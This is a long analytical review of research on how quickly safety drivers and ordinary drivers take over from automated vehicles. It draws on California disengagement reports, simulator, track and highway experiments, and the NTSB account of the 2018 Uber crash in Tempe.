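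Alerts also became rarer as the cars accumulated miles. Automotive Fleet reported that Google's cars went from one software-initiated disengagement every 785 miles at the end of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later. Drivers may have responded more slowly because they had less reason to expect an alert at any given moment, even if they did not trust the system too much or watch the road less. The remaining faults may also have differed from the ones that engineers had fixed. In addition, the significance tests treat each event as independent, although one driver probably contributed many of them.

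Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers took over unprompted more often in months when the software disengaged more often per mile, with a correlation of 0.73. They argued that drivers who had seen more failures trusted the system less. But an unreliable system gives drivers more reasons to intervene, whatever they think of it. The data also combine two companies with very different disengagement rates, about one every 1.7 miles for Mercedes-Benz and one every 1,244 miles for Google, which could produce a strong correlation even if there were none within either company.

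The slowing is therefore a weak trend in fleets, and it concerns responses to an alert. A driver who has stopped watching the road may still grab the wheel quickly when an alarm sounds. Testing Koopman and Osyk's argument that supervision gets worse as systems improve would require the share of failures that drivers missed, which the companies did not have to report.

### Whether the reports can show differences between drivers

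Companies did not have to identify the driver in their disengagement reports, although they had given the state each driver's name and licence number when they applied for permission to test. The entries that Banerjee and colleagues reproduce give details such as the date, the weather and the cause. One from Nissan identifies the car as "Leaf #1 (Alfa)" but refers to the person in it only as the "driver".

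The public data don't include even an anonymous code for each driver, so nobody can use them to separate differences between drivers from variation in one driver's responses. Google's standard deviation of 0.53 s could come from drivers who were all alike but responded faster to some alerts than to others, or from a group of consistently fast drivers and a few consistently slow ones. Only in the second case might a company have reason to train the slow drivers differently. Companies could find out which explanation is right from their own logs, if these record who was in the seat.

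### Formats, rounding and missing events

The state did not prescribe a format, and the layout and amount of detail varied between companies and from year to year. Banerjee and colleagues converted the scanned documents with text-recognition software, and by hand where that failed.

Some companies reported entries such as "< 1 sec" instead of exact times, which Dixit and colleagues excluded as useless for their purpose. Where a company gave a range, Banerjee and colleagues used its upper limit, so a response that took 0.6 s but was reported as "less than 1 s" would count as 1.0 s. Their average of 0.85 s therefore mixes measurements with upper limits, and the true mean could be lower.

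Many events have no usable reaction time. Dixit and colleagues had 165 times for system failures at Google, while the company reported 272 disengagements that its software started. They may have classed some of the rest under other causes, but they list only 26 times for those causes across both companies. Google averaged only the events it could measure, and did not make clear in its report which ones it could not. If it left out events in which drivers took control just before the alert, the average would omit some of the best performances, but if it left out confused or partial takeovers, the average would look too good.

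Companies also had to judge which takeovers to report. Google counted a driver's unprompted takeover only if safety had required it. It replayed these 69 events in a simulator and concluded that 13 would probably have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over. Another company could have used a different standard. Tesla reported no disengagements in the first period and 182 in 550 miles in the second. Differences between companies' figures therefore reflect their reporting habits as well as their technology and the roads they used.

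### Bosch and GM Cruise's planned tests

The 2014 rules required companies to state whether a disengagement resulted from a planned test of the technology. Bosch and GM Cruise said all of theirs did. Together they reported 2,351 disengagements in the two periods, 44% of the total that Banerjee and colleagues counted.

It is unclear what the two companies meant. They might have caused faults on purpose, which would make these events a large public record of injected faults on real roads, or they might have planned only the drives, with the disengagements happening naturally. Banerjee and colleagues adopt the second reading in a footnote, based on all the reports they had seen. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the category as part of "a planned fault injection campaign" and say that Bosch claimed its disengagements came from such experiments.

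The distinction would matter a great deal for reaction times, since a driver who knows that a colleague is about to cause a fault is ready for it. The uncertainty does not affect the 0.85 s average, because neither company is among the six whose reaction times Banerjee and colleagues plotted. It does affect any calculation of how often test vehicles fail, and it means that these 2,351 events cannot be used as evidence of how safety drivers respond to injected faults.

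### The end of reaction-time reporting

In March 2017 the state proposed new testing rules that still included the reaction time (California DMV, *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2017). By October it had dropped the reaction time because it could be difficult to measure in cases where the driver started the disengagement (California DMV, *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, 2017).

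This is a good reason to drop the reaction-time figure only for takeovers without an alert, which have no starting point for the measurement under the state's definition. The state could have kept the requirement for takeovers that follow an alarm, because the new rules also made companies report who had started each disengagement. The same revision ended the reporting of planned disengagements and introduced a common form for all companies, which would have removed some of the problems with the earlier data.

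The new rules took effect on 2 April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The reports due on 1 January 2018, covering the year to November 2017, were therefore the last that had to include reaction times. Companies continued to report disengagements, but without reaction times. The version of the rule in force in September 2024, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to report the cause of each disengagement and who or what started it, but not the reaction time or the driver's identity.

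### The 2026 rules

The rules approved in April 2026 replace disengagement reports with monthly reports of system failures. A reportable failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving and leads the safety driver to take over. Companies had to start reporting these failures 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the rules took effect on approval.

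In explaining the change, California DMV says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies and other commenters had argued that reporting all of these was burdensome. The department describes the old requirement as covering any switch-off of the autonomous mode, but the old text covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Still, companies had applied it so differently that their totals were hard to compare, which supports the department's broader complaint that the reports revealed little about safety.

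For each failure, the rules the California DMV adopted require the date, time, coordinates and a plain description of the cause. They do not require the safety driver's reaction time or identity, or whether the system gave an alert. Elsewhere, the rules require a company testing without a driver on board to describe the response times of its remote assistance, in which people outside the vehicle advise it when it cannot handle a situation, and to give the average and maximum connection delay.

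The new reports also leave out misses in which the driver never responds, because a company has to file a report only when the driver takes over. The company must report any resulting collision under a separate rule, but the state may never learn of a miss that ends harmlessly.

The department can ask for more information about a particular failure, including up to 30 seconds of data from before the event. Its examples include the vehicle's speed, camera footage and the system's steering and braking commands, but not the driver's movements. The list is open-ended, so the department could request a reaction time in an individual case.

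## Experiments in which the driver is warned to take over

California no longer collects reaction times, so most newer evidence about takeovers comes from experiments. In a typical experiment, an ordinary driver sits in a simulator and often reads, texts or does a memory task while the automation drives. A takeover request then sounds, for example because two crashed cars are blocking the lane. The simulator records how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

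These experiments measure responses to an alarm well, because the researchers know exactly when the alarm began and can change one condition, such as the participant's task, while keeping the rest the same. But most participants, unlike safety drivers, are free to look away from the road, have little training and cannot be hurt.

### What makes takeovers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, and their mean was 2.72 s, more than three times the Californian figure.

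The standard deviation of 1.45 s measures how much the averages differed, so it understates how much individuals differed. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some participants could have taken much longer than the average for their condition. Individual times also varied more in conditions with a longer average, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

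To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Change in condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time between the request and the system's limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
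| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual request* | −1.41 s |

Holding a device slowed people far more than looking at a fixed screen did, perhaps because they had to put it down first. The effect of a second takeover is more relevant to safety drivers, who take over routinely. Comparing first and second takeovers cannot show whether participants had learned how to take over or had come to expect another request. A safety driver would probably keep a learned skill from one shift to the next, but could stop expecting failures if they were rare.

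Participants using Level 2 automation had the role closest to a safety driver's, because they had to monitor the road. The average across their conditions was 2.14 s, compared with 2.80 s at Level 3 and above. Even the Level 2 average is about two and a half times the Californian average.

### When nothing is urgent

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more lead time, which is the time from the take-over request until the system reaches its limit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the averages for the most common lead times.

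| Lead time | Mean takeover time | Time left after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Participants with 7 s took more than twice as long as those with 3 s, but still had more time left afterwards.

Eriksson and Stanton then ran an experiment without time pressure. They asked 26 people to monitor the automation or read a newspaper, and to take over when the system prompted them. The participants were 20 to 52 years old and drove at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take over, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading.

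The person who took 25.7 s may not have needed that long, since nothing bad would have happened in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. For a company that keeps reaction times in a driver's history, a slow response to a harmless alert, such as a lost connection to a backup system, is likewise weak evidence that the driver would be slow in an emergency.

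In their 2026 review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues still cite the 2.72 s average takeover time, but conclude that no general figure applies to all situations. The studies they compare recommend lead times of 5 to 15 s. On average, the recommended lead time exceeds the takeover time by 6 s, because drivers need time to deal with the situation after their first input. If the lead time is very long, however, drivers may mistake the request for a false alarm.

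### Takeover requests in real cars

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023) describes a later experiment on public roads. Its 30 participants each received four requests, after five or six minutes of automated driving during which they could do other tasks. All of them switched off the automation within 10 s, but they looked up, moved their hands and took control in different orders and at different times. Pipkorn and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found that where participants were looking when the request came mattered more than how many requests they had already had.

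Simulators may make people look slower than they are. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) includes a table of results from the literature. In one comparison in the table, drivers with no other task took an average of 3.08 s to complete the takeover action in a real Tesla and 4.56 s in a simulator. The table also lists averages of 0.7 to 3.6 s from a test-track study whose participants did tasks such as reading email.

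Real cars sometimes give drivers less warning than experimenters do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 s before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 s before. Both lead times are shorter than the shortest of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis. A driver who waited for the request would usually react too late, so in practice the driver would have to notice the drift before the request came.

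### Why safety drivers' reported times are shorter

The Californian average of about 0.84 s and the experimental average of 2.72 s are both measured from an alert, but the drivers and their situations differed. Safety drivers were supposed to be watching the road, had trained for takeovers and did them repeatedly. Most participants in the experiments had another task, and their hands were off the wheel because Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required a hand on it. A safety driver whose hands are already on or near the wheel saves the time it takes to move them there.

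These differences are large enough to account for most of the gap. Conditions in which participants held a device averaged 3.61 s. Subtracting 1.33 s for the device and 1.00 s for having taken over before leaves 1.28 s. This calculation is rough, because the two effects come from different sets of studies and may not add up. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, participants who had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign took an average of 0.87 s, about the same as the Californian average.

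The remaining gap may partly reflect how companies measured, since some may have timed only to the first touch of the wheel, whereas the meta-analysis required steering, braking or a button press. Not all the times reported by manufacturers are below a second. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 s and company averages ranging from 0.83 s to 3.10 s. These takeovers may overlap with the Californian data.

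### The Mineta study

Favaro and colleagues at the Mineta Transportation Institute in San José gave ordinary drivers a role closer to a safety driver's. They told participants to watch the road throughout, gave them no other task and said the automation might or might not fail. Four of the 40 recruits dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 36.

The simulated car drove itself along a highway for up to 30 minutes. Just before a bend, the automation switched off and a voice repeated "Danger! Take back control" until the participant did so. An icon also appeared on the central screen, though half of the participants said they never saw it. If the participant didn't steer, the car would continue straight and leave its lane.

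The researchers varied the participant's age (18–35, 35–55 or over 55), the speed when the automation failed (55 or 65 mph) and the time under automation (up to 10, 10–20 or 20–30 minutes). That gave 18 combinations with only two people in each, so the results are preliminary.

Every participant steered before using a pedal. The distribution of response times peaked at 1.29 s for steering, 4.27 s for the accelerator and 5.11 s for the brake. The car's maximum distance from the lane centre averaged 1.45 m, compared with 0.60 m when the same people had driven the bend manually. For 25 of the 36 participants, the car went more than 0.85 m off centre, far enough for a wheel to cross the line.

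Many of them may have left the lane because they had so little time. The bend in this simulator had a radius of 400 m, and a car that goes straight on for *s* metres from the start of such a bend ends up about *s*²/800 metres off centre. It is 0.85 m off centre after about 26 m, which takes 1.06 s at 55 mph and 0.90 s at 65 mph. Participants probably had slightly longer, because the automation switched off just before the bend, but a driver who began steering at 1.29 s could still easily cross the line despite steering well from then on.

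Average maximum drift rose from 0.91 m at 55 mph to 1.99 m at 65 mph. By the same formula, a driver with the same reaction time would drift about 40% further at the higher speed. Drift more than doubled, so participants may also have controlled the car less well after taking over. Eight participants, all at 55 mph, kept closer to the lane centre after the takeover than in their manual drive.

The other two factors, age and time under automation, had less consistent effects. The oldest group had the smallest average drift, but the differences between age groups were not statistically significant. Drift increased with time under automation, but the result was borderline (*p* = 0.046), and there was no significant effect on a second measure, the total drift over the first 150 m. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that people take over less well after supervising for longer.

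### Fast and good takeovers

After steering, 28 of the 36 participants in the Mineta study pressed the accelerator before the brake, and speeds reached almost 90 mph. When the researchers asked them later which pedal they had used first, about a third of the 28 said the brake. Of the 25 participants who left the lane, 24 believed they had stayed in it.

Accelerating was not necessarily a mistake. The car began to slow down when the automation stopped pressing the accelerator, and some participants may have wanted to maintain their speed. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of 30 people, most participants accelerated when the situation was not critical and braked when it was. Some of the false memories may have been of later braking, since participants had to brake and park after the bend, shortly before they filled in the questionnaire.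 Whatever the cause, a company would sometimes record the wrong answer if it asked its safety drivers what they had done instead of logging their use of the pedals.

Reaction time alone would not reveal these problems. A driver who started steering within 1.3 s could be recorded as quick even after accelerating and leaving the lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an earlier study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

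Faster takeovers may even be rougher. Sekadakis and Yannis combined 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*. Shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking or acceleration, sharper sideways movement and more variation in lane position, according to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety site at the National Technical University of Athens. The quick response may not cause the rougher driving, since an urgent situation can require both a fast response and a hard manoeuvre.

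On real roads, the danger often continues to grow after a takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* covers ordinary drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, and measures time from the switch to manual control instead of from a request. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead at the switch. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the switch.

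Some researchers now measure the speed and quality of a takeover separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) uses ten measures, divided into reaction times, the driver's own view of the takeover and objective measures of its quality. A testing company could similarly record the largest drift and the shortest time to collision alongside each reaction time.

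## Experiments in which the automation fails without warning

Experiments with silent faults most closely resemble a safety driver's task, because participants must watch the road and decide for themselves when to take over.

The results below come from ordinary drivers. In the experiment that most resembles a test drive, 28% of them hit an obstacle, although nearly all were looking at the road.

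### Staging a silent fault safely

In a simulator, researchers can cause any fault without danger. In *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures* (2013), Nilsson, Strand and colleagues altered the signals inside a simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set gap to the vehicle ahead. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021), McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues used the vehicle ahead to hide a stalled car until that vehicle changed lanes. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues gave participants virtual-reality headsets and made the automation steer towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected the motorcycle.

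Simulated faults can copy real ones. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* recorded how a Volkswagen and a Tesla with driver assistance behaved on a winding country road, then used the recordings to program a simulated car that drifted into the oncoming lane in a bend. However, Pipkorn (2022) notes in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that simulator participants know nothing can hurt them, so they may take more risks than they would on a road.

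*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested drivers in a real car on a test track, with a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon as a soft obstacle. A trained driver in the back seat controlled the car while the participant in front supervised what seemed to be very reliable automation. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the responses of 76 of the participants in detail.

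Steering faults in a real car are harder to stage, because someone must be able to overrule them at once. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* tested steering failures in a Jeep with a prototype steering system, on a closed track at up to 110 km/h, with extra equipment to keep the experimenter in control. Witt, Raisch and colleagues triggered steering faults on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, presented at the 27th ESV conference on vehicle safety. They used a BMW test car with a second set of pedals. A trained driver in the passenger seat pressed a switch to start the drift, and could brake or grab the wheel. The car always drifted towards the shoulder, and only when no vehicle or debris was in the way. The steering assistant was weak enough for the participant to overrule with a small movement.

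Witt and colleagues mention one similar test-track study, by Schneider, Ahrens and Pruksch (2022), which also examined drifts during hands-free Level 2 driving.

On a highway, experimenters can safely cause only mild faults that leave room for error, so drivers are likely to cope better with these than with the worst faults of an unfinished system.

| Experiment | Participants and setting | What they knew | Silent fault and time available | Failures per person | Result |
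|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson and colleagues | 48 drivers, moving simulator | Nothing about failures | Unwanted acceleration, 10 s to collision | 2 of the 4 faults | 0 of 21 collided |
| | | | No braking, just over 5 s | | 3 of 22 collided |
| | | | Weak braking, 8–9 s | | 9 of 21 collided |
| | | | Speeding, no collision ahead | | 8 of 22 never responded |
| Victor and colleagues; Pipkorn and colleagues | 76 drivers, test track | They had to supervise, and the system could miss objects | Undetected obstacle, in view again about 3 s ahead | 1 | 21 hit it |
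| Witt and colleagues | 20 drivers (18 analysed), highway | They had already had one drift, with a warning | Steering drift towards the shoulder | 2, one of them silent | All steered back |
| McDonald and colleagues | 64 drivers, simulator | The system would ask for help at its limits | Stalled car 5 or 10 s ahead, or the vehicle ahead braking | 4, silent for half of the drivers | 11 crashes in 256 drives, silent and alerted together |
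| George and colleagues | 24 drivers, simulator | The system might cause a collision | Steering towards a motorcycle | 8 | Faster reactions when driver and automation steered together |

Pipkorn and colleagues would not call the event in their experiment a failure because, according to its instructions, the system could miss objects. They use "silent failure" only for a system that does not work as intended. A safety driver has to respond to both kinds of event in the same way.

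### Eyes on the road

The participants in Victor and colleagues' track experiments drove for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h behind another car. An obstacle first came into view about 11 s ahead, as they passed over a crest. The car in front then hid the obstacle until that car swerved out of the lane, when the test car was about 60 m from the obstacle. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

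A driver who was ready to act had enough time. Full braking at 7 m/s² from 70 km/h takes about 27 m, so a driver who braked within 1.7 s of the swerve would have stopped before the obstacle. Only 6 of the 76 drivers braked, and most of the others steered around the obstacle. The 21 who crashed steered late or not at all. About half of them had not begun to steer when they hit the obstacle, and a third had not touched the wheel.

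All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues also looked for the first visible sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck, and compared participants by how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle.

| Median time before reaching the obstacle | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
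|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| First steering | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the trusting drivers waited longer before they steered. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. An experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. When the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

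The comparison between trusting and distrustful drivers is weaker than it looks. Participants rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit a balloon car had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the system. None of the 26 distrustful drivers crashed, but this doesn't prove that distrust protects a driver completely, since a true crash rate of 11% could still produce the same result.

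About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead unusually little during the preceding half hour. A camera that checked only for glances away at the critical moment would have missed almost all of them, but one that measured attention over the whole drive might have identified most. Tasks unrelated to driving can make matters worse. Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, report that such tasks changed how people responded to silent failures and where they looked.

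### Hands on the wheel

Thirty of the 76 track participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and received reminders if they let go. Nine of them crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off (26%). The rule also did not make people steer earlier. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

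Keeping hands on the wheel may help more when the fault is in the steering than when the car fails to detect an obstacle. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn and may resist by reflex, but an undetected obstacle doesn't move the wheel. Llaneras and others, also cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, studied silent lane drifts and found that more drivers intervened successfully when the car made those who ignored attention reminders put their hands back on the wheel. Witt and colleagues found that hands-free drivers started steering almost as soon as they touched the wheel, so having their hands already there would probably have saved some time.

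George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation. In shared steering, both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other mode, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough, then resumed control. Reaction times were measured from the start of the automation's wrong turn. They were shorter with shared steering by 1.33 standard deviations, which is a very large difference. Some of that difference may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different sign of the driver's response in each mode. The shortest time to collision with the motorcycle, which does not depend on that choice, was also better with shared steering, but only by 0.35 standard deviations.

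### Why a mild fault can bring a later response

In Nilsson and colleagues' simulator, drivers followed another car at 110 km/h with a gap of 2 s. The car ahead then braked to a stop at about 4 m/s². For some drivers the cruise control did not brake at all, and for others it braked too weakly. Weak braking gave drivers more time but led to three times as many collisions as no braking.

For the car to hit the one ahead after 8 to 9 s, the faulty system must have braked at an average of about 2 m/s², half as hard as the car in front. A driver who then braked fully at 7 m/s² could wait an estimated 7.3 s and still stop in time, compared with 3.7 s when the system did not brake at all. Yet 43% of drivers collided when the system braked weakly, compared with 14% when it did not brake. With groups this small, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in 20, so the result needs repeating.

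Nilsson and colleagues think that the weak braking misled drivers. For the first few seconds, the car behaved as they expected a working system to behave. By the time they saw that it was not braking hard enough, it was too late. When the system did not brake at all, the failure was obvious sooner.

McDonald and colleagues' evidence accumulation model shows how this could work. If *ε* is the part of the looming that the driver did not expect, as a share of the image's size per second, the evidence *A* increases on average at the rate

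d*A*/d*t* = 7.7*ε* + 0.3

and the driver brakes when *A* reaches 1. The two numbers are the ones that best matched braking times in the simulator. If *ε* is a constant 0.2, which is what an entirely unexpected approach with 5 s to collision would give, the driver brakes after 0.54 s. If the system's weak braking makes most of the approach seem normal and *ε* is only 0.05, the delay is 1.46 s. The model fitted the times better than a lognormal distribution, which takes no account of what the driver sees.

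A driver can respond later to a mild fault than to a severe one and still be safer. In the earlier steering example, the edge of the car was 0.9 m from the lane line and the driver could correct the drift at a net 3 m/s². Suppose the driver notices a drift once the car is 0.2 m off its path, and steers 0.4 s after that. If the fault pushes the car sideways at 2 m/s², the driver steers after 0.85 s, about 0.1 s too late to keep the car in its lane. If it pushes at only 0.5 m/s², the driver steers after 1.29 s, with almost 0.5 s to spare. A mild fault becomes dangerous when the driver waits after noticing it, or mistakes it for normal behaviour, and so delays steering by more than the spare time.

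The outcome also depends on the speed of the crash. Collisions after weak braking happened at an average of 36 km/h, compared with 82 km/h after no braking, and so involved roughly a fifth of the energy. Nilsson and colleagues concluded that a failing system should keep braking as much as it can while making the failure obvious. A company that counted only missed faults would rank weak braking as worse than no braking, even though it might not cause more injuries.

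Drivers responded most slowly when the fault posed no immediate danger. In one scenario the cruise control exceeded its speed limit of 110 km/h and followed a faster car up to 150 km/h. The 14 drivers who intervened took an average of 15.4 s from the moment the car passed 110 km/h, and another eight did nothing within 30 s of the fault. Counting those eight as if they had responded when the researchers stopped waiting raises the average to about 20 s, which is still an underestimate. Some of these drivers may have noticed the fault but not minded, since the gap to the car ahead never shrank.

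Drivers may also notice a wrong action more easily than a missing one. In Witt and colleagues' study, where the car steered out of its lane, every driver responded within 1.44 s of the start of the drift. None of Nilsson and colleagues' participants collided when the cruise control accelerated for no reason. The crashes came when the car failed to brake hard enough or to avoid an obstacle. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the time available and the drivers' attention also differed. In an older simulator study that Nilsson and colleagues cite, however, 33% of drivers collided after an unwanted acceleration.

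### Knowing that the system may fail

Telling people about the system's weaknesses did not keep them safe. Of the 76 track participants, 60 had detailed classroom training and the other 16 had written instructions. Both covered the system's limits and the driver's duty to intervene, with objects in the lane as an example. In a 1995 simulator study summarised by Nilsson and colleagues, five of ten drivers ran into a stationary queue although they knew their cruise control could not respond to one. People can evidently remember a rule and still fail to recognise a situation where it applies.

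Wrong beliefs did not always lead to a late response, however. In interviews after the highway drives in Phoenix, 8 of the 18 drivers said that the system was responsible for the driving, but they still grabbed the wheel quickly when the car left its lane. A sideways movement may be alarming enough to make people act whatever they believe about their role. When there is an obstacle ahead, drivers who believe the system is responsible may wait for the car to avoid it.

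An alarm seems to help more than advance instructions. In a second track experiment, described in Pipkorn (2020), *The automation effect*, the car issued a takeover request shortly before the obstacle came into view, and nobody crashed. But these participants were using automation they did not have to supervise, so the alarm was not the only difference. On the highway, drivers also reacted significantly faster to the drift that came with a warning.

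McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between silent and alerted failures in takeover time or shortest time to collision, though the median takeover time was longer without an alert in every scenario. They describe their results as a "best case scenario" because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused. They also left out the 11 drives that ended in a crash. If most of those drives were silent failures, leaving them out removed the strongest evidence that silent failures are dangerous.

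### Only the first fault is a complete surprise

After the first failure, drivers partly expect another, so a fifth or sixth fault in the same session tests their skill at a known task more than their reaction to an unexpected fault. Drivers will still remember the earlier faults even if researchers change the place or type of the next one.

The order of the faults affects the results of most of the experiments above. In the Phoenix study, the drift without a warning always came after the one with a warning. If practice made drivers faster, the study understates how much longer they take to react without a warning. It could instead overstate the difference if the first drift taught drivers to wait for an alarm.

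McDonald and colleagues' participants practised one takeover and then completed four drives, each with a failure. They had been told that the system would ask for help, so the first silent failure contradicted their instructions. By the second drive, those in the silent group had reason to expect no help, which may be why they did almost as well as the others. Nilsson and colleagues gave each person two different faults and balanced the order, so about half of the responses to each fault came from people who had already experienced one. Balancing stops the order from favouring one fault, but the collision rates still average surprised and less surprised drivers together, so they may understate the collision rate at a first failure.

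Participants in George and colleagues' experiment experienced a failure in all eight of their automated drives. The researchers varied which motorcycle was the target, so participants could not learn exactly when the car would swerve, but they could soon be confident that it would. The results can show which kind of steering allows a faster correction, but they are little evidence of how quickly someone would respond after weeks without a failure.

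The track experiments avoided the problem by giving each participant a single event, so half an hour of driving yields only one response. Even with 76 people, the crash rate of 28% has an error range of about 19 to 39%. It is also hard to judge an individual from a single event, because a person who crashed may be a poor supervisor or may have been unlucky. Repeating the test would help distinguish the two if the person could be surprised again in the same way.

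### From ordinary drivers to safety drivers

Trained drivers took part in several of these experiments as members of the research team rather than as test subjects. In Phoenix, BMW's instructors had taught them to control the car from the passenger seat during violent manoeuvres. Because the drivers chose when each fault occurred, their reactions could not show how a safety driver responds to an unexpected one.

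Safety drivers may do better than the participants because their job is to look for failures, they have practised taking over, and in an early prototype they see failures often. The track results offer some support for this, since nobody who reported low trust in the car crashed. But low trust on the day of an experiment may not last through months of work. A safety driver who has watched a mature system avoid hundreds of stopped cars has far more reason to expect it to avoid the next one than someone who has used it for 30 minutes.

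Comparing regular users of driver assistance with novices gives only limited evidence of how practice affects drivers. Witt and colleagues interviewed 7 regular users and 11 novices. Six of the regular users knew that they were responsible for the driving, compared with four of the novices. The two groups' reaction times did not differ significantly, but with so few people the comparison could detect only a large effect.

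The percentages should not be applied to safety drivers. The crash rate of 28% depended on one obstacle, one speed and one gap, and a trained person might do much better or, late in a long shift, worse. The way the drivers failed is more likely to carry over. They saw the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it. A safety driver has to decide whether to wait or take over every time the vehicle approaches something it should avoid, and taking over early each time would prevent the company from finding out whether the system works.

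A company could measure its safety drivers' reaction times directly by injecting one fault per driver on a closed course, with no advance notice and no alert from the system, after several uneventful shifts in the same vehicle. It would have to time the drivers who responded, count those who never did, and keep drivers who had taken the test from telling the others.

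## Crash investigations and studies of safety drivers at work

Crash investigators can sometimes establish both what a safety driver was doing before a fault and how quickly the driver responded. They had unusually complete evidence for the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver looked down for about five of the six seconds before the impact, and the system gave no alert until 0.2 s before it.

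### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, compared the vehicle's data with video from a camera facing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the times in the first column, and the last column follows from them.

| Time before impact | Event | Time until the driver steered |
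|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driver looks down | About 6 s |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | 5.58 s |
| 3.9 s | SUV leaves a bend, with the pedestrian in the next lane | 3.88 s |
| 2.6 s | System reclassifies her as a bicycle | 2.58 s |
| 1.5 s | System plans to steer around an unknown object | 1.48 s |
| 1.2 s | System predicts a collision but holds back braking, without an alert | 1.18 s |
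| About 1 s | Driver looks up | About 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Alert sounds as the system plans to slow gradually | 0.18 s |
| 0.02 s | Driver steers left | – |
| 0 s | SUV hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph | – |

The driver braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking across the road as a stationary object, or as a vehicle travelling along the next lane. By the time it predicted a collision, avoiding one would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 m/s². Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, partly to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and partly to let the driver take over. But the system did not alert the driver when this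 second began, so the driver had no warning of the fault from it until 0.2 s before impact.

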